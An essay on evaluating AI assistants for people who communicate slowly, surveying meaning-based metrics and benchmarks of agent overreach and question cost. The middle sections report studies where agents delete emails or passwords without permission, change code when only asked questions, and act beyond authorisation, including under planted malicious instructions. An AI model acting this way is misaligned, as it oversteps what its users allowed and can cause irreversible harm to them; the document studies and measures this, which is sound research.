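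People can also disagree about which changes are harmless. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a recogniser that shortens "Um, let's maybe just open the window?" to "Let's open the window?" The word error rate is 42.9%, but they count the meaning as intact. That is right for a carer who has to open the window. A speaker who chose "maybe just" to sound tentative might disagree, especially if the device did this to her every day.

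Many researchers use similarity of meaning instead. A language model turns each text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and the score depends on how close the lists are. Gu and colleagues checked two such scores against the majority verdict of five people on whether each transcription error changed the meaning. Even with its best cut-off, BERTScore flagged 91% of the errors that changed the meaning, but only 21% of its flags were right. SMART, in which a language model judges each error separately using a set of criteria and the surrounding sentences, found 83% of these errors, and 86% of its flags were right.

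Those recordings came from lectures and lessons. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that researchers have done little to validate similarity scores on dysarthric speech, which is hard to understand because the speaker's muscles are weak or poorly controlled. SemScore, described in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), is an exception. It had a correlation of 0.89 with people's judgements of how intelligible dysarthric speech was. The score combines similarity of meaning, similarity of sound and an estimate of whether each text implies the other.

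Checking implication in both directions could help detect added content. "Open the window, I feel ill" implies "Open the window", but "Open the window" doesn't imply that the speaker feels ill. SemScore averages the two directions, which hides the difference. Reporting them separately could show whether the assistant had added something or left something out.

### Acceptance and later review

Acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that a person keeps. It needs no reference text, so developers can collect it from ordinary use. But it can rise because people are too tired to object, as in the earlier example of morning and evening guesses. It also leaves out questions the person had to answer before a suggestion appeared.

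Frisch and colleagues propose combining several kinds of evidence. Before a system reaches users, developers could use language models to score its text for similarity of meaning. In live studies, they could ask users how well the text matched their intent, and record when users accept a prediction as close enough and when they feel they have to edit it. Role-played tasks could show whether a message achieved its purpose.

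They suggest measuring effort by counting switch presses, estimating how much the person has to move and search the screen, and using workload questionnaires. To assess conversation, they would measure the delay between wanting to speak and signalling it, and interview the person's conversation partners. They warn that a high entry rate can hide a loss of autonomy or of the person's own voice.

They also suggest that people could later review their own logs and rate how accurate each AI-assisted utterance was and how much control they kept while composing it. The woman could mark added content separately from wrong meanings, whereas a single satisfaction score would combine the two.

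When she reviews sentences later, she may have forgotten what she meant or got used to the way the assistant talks. Reviewing also takes effort, and if she needs 13 seconds to read and rate each sentence, 40 sentences take almost nine minutes. If she finds four of the 40 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anything from 4% to 23%. The sample should therefore include extra sentences from times when errors are most likely, such as the evening, and the tester should correct for this when estimating the overall rate. Frisch and colleagues propose these ideas but report no trial of them.

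### Agents that exceed their instructions

None of these measures would reliably detect the overreach in the fan example. Researchers have begun to count unauthorised actions directly, mainly in language-model agents that handle files, email and online accounts.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks an agent which of her emails she could archive or delete. The agent lists them, but has already deleted several. They were only promotions, so a test for harm would find nothing wrong. To measure this kind of overreach, the researchers built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases.

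Each task has a contract that states the instruction, what counts as finishing, and one or more actions the person did not authorise. The test environment does not block those actions, so the agent has to hold back on its own. It can contact a simulated principal, who replies only when asked. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the logs, and a human checker agreed with 97 of 100 of its verdicts about overstepping.

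The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so task success did not indicate whether an agent had overstepped. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% with low effort, 19.1% with high). The true rates may be higher because the test counts only the actions listed in the contract.

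In AuthorizationBench's matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The ordinary pressures include vague and ambiguous requests, which people who save keystrokes can hardly avoid making, but AuthorizationBench did not specifically test one-word messages.

Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. This is a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area, but agents may ask more readily in tasks where the limits are easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues say studies with real principals are needed before anyone concludes that asking reduces overstepping.

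Even if asking caused the whole difference of 7.6 percentage points, an agent would have to consult the principal in about 13 runs to prevent one overstep. At one question per run and 13 seconds per answer, that is almost three minutes of effort for the woman. She might gladly make that effort to prevent a wrong payment, but not to stop the assistant from archiving an email. Answering did not tire the simulated principal, so the results do not account for this effort.

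A person can also reduce overreach by saying in advance what the agent may do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using a method called OverEager-Gen. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a messy folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of some passwords, and a careless agent deletes both. The researchers prepared two versions of each of 76 scenarios, differing only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. When Claude Code, a programming agent, ran on the model GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the share of runs with an overreach from 0% to 17.1%. With two other models, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8% and from 3.9% to 21.1%.

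These figures probably overstate the usual effect. In a larger set of scenarios, where the wording, files and distractions also varied, the same agent and model showed a difference of only 2.6 percentage points. The result still matters for test design, because a test that spells out every limit measures whether an agent obeys written limits, not whether it can infer them. An AAC user will seldom type out what is off limits, so most test requests should omit it. A developer could separately test a statement of limits that the user saves once and the assistant applies to every request.

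The software around the model made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a framework that asks before it continues. Across the three models tested in every framework, rates were 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands and, apart from that 27.7%, 5.4% to 13.5% in the more permissive frameworks. OpenHands also completed about as many tasks as the others. However, Qu and colleagues did not penalize its questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much work they gave the user.

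An agent can also mistake a question for an instruction. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real programming sessions, cut each one partway through and had a model play the user from that point. In one set of tests, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 changed something anyway in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked how feasible something was, and DeepSeek replied that it had already carried out the idea.

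A human checker agreed with the automated judge on only seven of ten sampled verdicts. In the other three, the agent had edited comments or documents but not the working program, which the checker did not count as overreach. Some of the recorded overreach was therefore minor. Someone who types by gaze might enter "window open" to ask whether a window is open, leaving off the question mark to save a keystroke. An assistant prone to similar overreach may open the window.

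### When people approve what they did not ask for

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reasons to think that an assistant may overreach even when it asks first and the person says yes. In August 2026, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

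One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an automated reviewer approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
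| Requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They blocked significantly less than the group asked to approve each action, but their difference from the automated reviewer was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

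Whether those 133 actions were overreach is debatable. Yan defines overreach as going beyond the assigned task, and someone who knowingly approves an extra action has arguably authorised it. The agent asked 31 people in this group about phoning the airport, and all of them agreed, perhaps because the call seemed useful. But in 56 cases, participants had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take the action, and in 24 of those cases they later approved it. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or clicked without thinking. A tester can't tell which from a log of approvals, so they should also ask people afterwards which actions they had wanted.

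The study is a useful model because it reports prompts and time alongside blocked actions. Its participants could answer in a few seconds, which helps explain why the total times are so similar. For someone who needed 13 seconds for each prompt and each rule, approving every action would take 234 seconds. Writing four rules and answering the remaining prompts would take 194 seconds on the first day and 142 on later days, while using the automated reviewer would take 130. The automated reviewer would have been quicker and more protective than that person's own rules. The day was simulated and wrong answers did no harm, so people may be more careful with their own money and messages.

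### Counting the effort of questions

AuthorizationBench and OverEager-Gen count overreach but not the effort of answering an assistant's questions. An assistant that asked permission before every step could get a near-perfect score on either test, yet be unusable for someone who answers with a switch.

Some tests for programming agents do penalise bad questions. *LHAW* (2026) flags questions that repeat an earlier one, questions about information already in the task, and sets of three or more questions that bring too little improvement. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, combine the two sides in one number. They removed or blurred three to five essential facts in each task and let the agent ask for them. Precision is the share of its questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps it resolves by asking. The score, Ask-F1,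 is low if either is low:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps. Only four of the questions are relevant, and they resolve four of the gaps, so its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its score is 14.5%. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, had 61% recall and 54% precision and scored 57.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex had similar precision, at 55%, but resolved only 14% of the gaps and scored 22.3%.

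Ask-F1 still gives all relevant questions equal weight. A list that the woman can answer in 7 seconds counts the same as an open question that takes her a minute, and a question that prevents a wrong payment scores no higher than one that settles the wording of a heading. REVOIR's score better reflects these differences because it subtracts the user's effort from the quality of the result.

A simple two-sided score adds up the seconds the person loses. In an invented example, two assistants each handle 100 requests from the same person. Repairing an ordinary error takes 60 seconds, and the person would spend 600 seconds to avoid a serious one.

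| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2 | 40 |
| Repairable errors | 9 | 3 |
| Serious errors | 3 | 0 |
| Total if a question takes 13 seconds | 2,366 seconds | 700 seconds |
| Total if a question takes 60 seconds | 2,460 seconds | 2,580 seconds |

B would rank higher on a test that counted only overreach, with three errors against 12. B also does much better on the two-sided score at 13 seconds per question. The two are equal at about 57 seconds, and B does worse at 60.

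A question can take 60 seconds to answer because of how the assistant asks it. At the speed of the gaze typist who tried SpeakFaster in the lab, typing a 15-letter answer takes a minute, while choosing from a list of sentences takes about 13 seconds. B could therefore regain its lead by offering lists instead of open questions. If answers took longer because the person was slower at everything, repairs would take proportionally longer too. A's total would then be about 4,410 seconds and B's about 3,230, so B would stay ahead.

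The total also depends heavily on the 600 seconds assigned to a serious error. A's three serious errors account for 1,800 of its seconds. If each counted for only 60, A would have the lower total even at 20 seconds per question. Testers should therefore publish the separate counts so that people can apply their own weights.

### An evaluation for people with slow input

To count wrong meanings, a tester has to know what the person intended. The simplest way is to give participants a goal, preferably as a picture or a short scene so that they choose their own words. Most goals can be ordinary, but some should be things a language model would be unlikely to predict, such as a complaint about the carer, a joke in poor taste or a remark about a bird at the window. Frisch and colleagues also suggest using phrases with rare words, and asking people to write something they think will be difficult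 for the system. Some goals should rule out details and actions that the system is likely to add, so that the tester can also count additions and unauthorised actions.

A tester who knows the user's goals can also identify needless questions. After the session, the tester can rerun the same input and make the software act without asking, to see whether it guesses right. One right guess could be luck, so the comparison has to cover many similar requests. If the software would have guessed right 98 times in 100 and a mistake takes 60 seconds to repair, asking saves an average of 1.2 seconds, which is less time than almost anyone needs to answer.

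The tester should then change the input and see whether the output changes with it. Message-passing tests did this for facilitated communication, and a tester can do it for a shared cursor by sending random signals. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested software this way that was supposed to turn scalp recordings into sentences. They fed it random numbers instead of brain signals, and it scored about the same. With one language model, 13.7% of the output words matched the reference when the input was real and 13.9% when it was random.

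Earlier studies reported much higher scores, partly because their software received the correct previous word at every step of the test. Supplying those words roughly tripled the match to 39.3%, again with either kind of input. Without them, the software often produced sentences beginning "He was", even for a film review. Zhang, Bao and colleagues argue in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) that unstable recordings in the older test data confused the debate. They have built a new data set for testing models without supplying the correct words.

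When there is no input, a system should usually output nothing. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study in which a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. It also cites a study that found invented content more often in recordings with long pauses or a weak voice, both common among people who need AAC.

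For an assistant that reads typed text, the tester can replace the woman's letters with someone else's while keeping the room and the conversation the same. Suppose the assistant infers her intent correctly 80% of the time with her own input and 55% of the time with a stranger's. Context alone then accounts for most of its success, and it may do badly whenever she wants something unexpected. The tester can also try small changes, such as replacing "open" with "close", which should reverse the action.

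The tester should also check calibration separately for ordinary and unusual requests. Suppose an assistant says it is 90% sure of each of 100 guesses and is right about 90 of them. It looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it could be right 95% of the time on 90 ordinary requests and 45% of the time on ten unusual ones. The tester should compare morning with evening too, because tired people make more input errors in the evening.

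Studies should also report results for each person. An assistant that saves nine people two minutes each a day and wastes eight minutes of a tenth person's day saves an average of one minute. Someone who saw only the average would recommend it to everyone, including the person it harms. The participants have to be people who use slow channels in daily life, for the same reason as with SpeakFaster.

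Testers should separately count errors that nobody can undo, such as a mistaken payment or a wrong sentence already spoken to a doctor. These errors are rare, so a short test may miss them. If 100 requests produce no such error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and it takes about 1,000 requests without one to lower that limit to 0.3%. At a minute per request, those would take the woman nearly 17 hours, so testers will have to look for most of these errors by replaying recorded input through the software without actually sending the payments or messages.
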